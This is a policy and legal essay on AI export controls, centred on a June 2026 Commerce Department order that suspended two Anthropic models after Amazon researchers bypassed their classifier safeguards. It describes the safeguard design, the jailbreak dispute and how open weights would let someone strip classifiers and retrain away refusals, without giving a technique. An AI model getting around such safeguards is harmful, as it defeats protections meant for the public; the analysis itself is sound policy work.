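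Stout argues that the greater harm will be stronger competitors. He cites research on a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. The National Research Council had noticed a similar pattern in other industries, where strong foreign competitors appeared soon after strict American controls, but cautioned that the timing did not prove that the controls were the cause.

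Stout worries most that companies around the world will come to depend on Chinese chips and models together. A study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions found that in the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up about 17 percent of open-model downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than those from American developers.

That shift began before the United States cut off foreign access to any hosted model, so such restrictions cannot explain it. Chinese open-weight models were already free to download, often good enough, and available in many sizes. Download counts also leave out people who use a model through a cloud service and include many who try a model only once, so they do not show whether the 2026 restrictions have driven paying customers away from American companies. Customers who fear losing access have a good reason to keep a downloaded model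 in reserve, but that is not yet evidence that American companies have lost much business.

The record of encryption controls is a good guide to controlling research knowledge and published weights, where rules may slow ordinary users but will not stop determined ones. It is a weaker guide to controlling hosted models, which a provider can withdraw, and chips, although the National Research Council found that controls worked better on encryption hardware than on software.

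## A worked case: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone within hours. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

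### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had more safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its users' requests. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model through distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have this safeguard for cybersecurity, and Anthropic gave it only to the vetted organizations in Project Glasswing.

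The US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had approved the release. But Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

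The two sides give different accounts of what happened next, though both could be true. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow problem.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for exports of the models, according to a passage that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie suggests that turning the models off for Americans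 too may have served a political purpose, but Anthropic could hardly have checked every user's nationality in one evening.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license, an exemption that also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said the listed organizations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials were now using an export law to choose which American organizations got the model back. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

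The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four:

1. Give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
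2. Tell the government quickly about significant misuse and jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.
3. Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. Work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, and none gave the government a veto over later releases. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 19 days offline.

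### The legal basis of the letter

The Commerce Department normally controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. An "is informed" letter instead tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic order was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

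Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's export rules, lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.
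- Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives that fear some basis, but finds no precedent for using this provision against foreigners from every country. The government could reply that someone in a friendly country might pass access on to Chinese intelligence. That would be a good reason to check intermediaries, but a weak reason to cut off a British engineer in Anthropic's office.

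An export-control specialist told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process in section 4817, and whether it had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

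The order also conflicted with the administration's own policy by requiring Anthropic to get a license. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. The R Street Institute notes that the executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Mayer Brown suggests a more ordinary method, in which the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria for the models it is worried about and place those models in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Every developer would then know in advance whether a new model was likely to need a license.

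### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even if the government has the authority to control a model, it still has to show that someone sent the model abroad or, for a deemed export, released "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the country. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer crosses the border.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control.

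| Possible target | Whose access would need a license | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can reach the file | Ordinary users never receive it |
| Certain dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Lutnick restricted the models as a whole |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Regulators have not treated remote use of software as an export |

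The government's claim is strongest for the weights, because someone who has the file has the technology itself. But restricting only the weights would not have affected the public, and it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the safeguards.

A dangerous answer from a model might count as technology too. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled items that the models would help people make. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model is unrelated to such items.

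Controlling every use of the model goes furthest beyond past practice. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

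The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can learn from the model's answers through distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the answers to object code, from which a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code. The law does not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That exclusion applies only inside the country, so the analogy is less helpful for users abroad. But distillation takes very many requests, which makes it a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one person from asking one question.

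Congress was already considering the gap in the law. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, they said that existing law did not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025). The bill was still pending at the end of June. The House vote and the senators' statement suggest that many lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority, but do not prove that they were right. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, which is consistent with BIS already having some.

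A court might have answered the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 in its legal software and sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The company argued that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The November 2026 chip rule left the question open because it requires licenses for the chips behind a service, not for using a model.

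The Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the authority plausible but also doubted that remote use is an export, so the two views are not far apart. The government probably had good authority over foreign employees who could access the weights, and much weaker authority over everyone else.

### Did the bypass create a new danger?

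Sacks said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon". The government also had reason to worry beyond what Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If one technique got past them, a better one might follow. In its launch post, Anthropic had acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute, after only a brief test, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden capabilities.

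Anthropic replied that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had mentioned the flaws but not the code. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models.

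Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the finding they examined had shut down its main product. But an outside security researcher who had read the findings reached a similar view, telling reporters that Amazon's staff had asked the model the kind of questions "normal defenders would ask". Anthropic also said that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on this technique, but it cannot rule out that someone would find a worse one.

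In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) explains that the two sides applied different standards. Anthropic asked whether the model added to what adversaries could already do. The government may have asked only whether it had a dangerous capability, as nearly every leading model does. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the government's standard, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. That argument is much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model, which its provider can still withdraw if the danger proves real.

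The government may have had other evidence. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report relied on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. If the report was true, it would explain Lutnick's reference to military intelligence better than a jailbreak does.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The researcher who had read Amazon's findings said that if national defense was the goal, the government had "scored an own goal". Defenders had a stronger complaint about Mythos 5 than about Fable 5, which already passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, a model the order did not cover. The order also did not cover Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Glasswing members had been using.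 Anthropic considered Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or only somewhat better for most purposes, so defenders probably lost some speed and convenience but still had a good tool.

A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was also a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organizations, since Anthropic had removed the cybersecurity safeguards for them. The government seems to have accepted this in part when it restored access to Mythos 5 for some of them four days before it cleared Fable 5.

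### Applying the earlier questions

Anthropic had not published the weights, so no copies were beyond the order's reach. The order could not recall answers people had already received, and it did not affect models that other companies had published.

Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days, too short a time for cheaper computing to matter much. Hosted models have a short lead over open-weight ones, but even that lead is much longer than 19 days. A ban lasting a year would have given rivals time to offer something as good.

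Licensing worked in that the government could identify the seller and the seller obeyed. But the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. R Street points out that an American could have legally asked a model a question and sent the answer to a foreigner. Foreign developers also needed no permission from Washington to offer their own models.

The order had none of the Freedman safeguards, though it is unsettled whether they apply to using a model. American users had the best free-speech claim, but the government could have answered that it had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone else.

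Under the order, defenders lost access to Mythos 5, and some of them were the first to get it back. Defenders had a head start before the order because Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public since its launch.

The clearest harms were the interruption and a stricter classifier that interferes with ordinary programming. R Street expects a greater harm, because foreign governments now know that Washington can cut off an American model without warning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company has since sold newer versions of Fable, so the order did not end the product. It is too early to know how many foreign customers have looked for alternatives.

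### Where the case differs from PGP

When federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, neither he nor they could do anything about the copies of PGP already on people's computers. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable 5 for every customer in a few hours. It later switched the model back on with a new classifier that applied to every user at once, whereas each PGP user would have had to install a new version. The government could also let one group use Mythos 5 but not others, and reverse that decision later. Reddie describes this as the difference between access to a capability, which crosses borders, and possession of the technology, which in this case did not.

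The comparison with encryption is closer on foreign alternatives. Critics of the encryption rules said that buyers abroad could get strong ciphers elsewhere, and Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do everything described in Amazon's report. The match is only partial, because the tests covered a few simple flaws and did not show that Kimi K2.7 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

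The burden on lawful users is also similar. Netscape could not separate foreigners from Americans when they downloaded its browser, so it gave everyone the weak version. Anthropic had the same problem and suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, Americans could keep access under a future order, but people would have to prove their nationality to use ordinary software.

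Both technologies also fit badly into laws that Congress wrote for other things. Karn's, Bernstein's and Junger's encryption lawsuits all ended without a final ruling on the rules they challenged, and Legion's ended in much the same way. In each case the government relaxed its restrictions before the courts could finish, so the legal question stayed open. Hoefer therefore overstates the lawsuits' outcome in writing that the encryption disputes settled that the government may control intangible code.

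### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had instead posted the same model's weights publicly on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time Lutnick wrote his letter three days later. Anthropic could have deleted its own link and asked other websites to remove theirs, as Meta did with LLaMA, but it could not have switched the model off.

If Fable 5's weights had been public, there would have been no dispute about a jailbreak, because there would have been few safeguards to bypass. The classifiers run separately from the model on the provider's servers, so someone with only the weights could run the model without them and retrain it to remove any remaining caution. The public would in effect have received Mythos 5. Officials would have had to consider everything the model could do, and Anthropic could not have answered by showing that older models could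 find the same few flaws.

Legally, the government would not have had to argue that asking a question is an export, but it would have faced the exemption for published material. To have both a good legal claim and a practical effect, it would have needed to act before 9 June. An order then would have raised a harder free-speech question, because it would have stopped Anthropic from publishing.

Computing power would have mattered more, because users would have had to supply or rent the hardware. The government could still have restricted chip sales and told American cloud companies not to offer the model, but these measures would have had little effect on a foreign intelligence agency with its own servers.

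Defenders and attackers would both have kept the model whatever the US government did. A company like Legion would not have lost it overnight, but the organizations in Project Glasswing would have had no head start, and Anthropic could not have made everyone use the new classifier.
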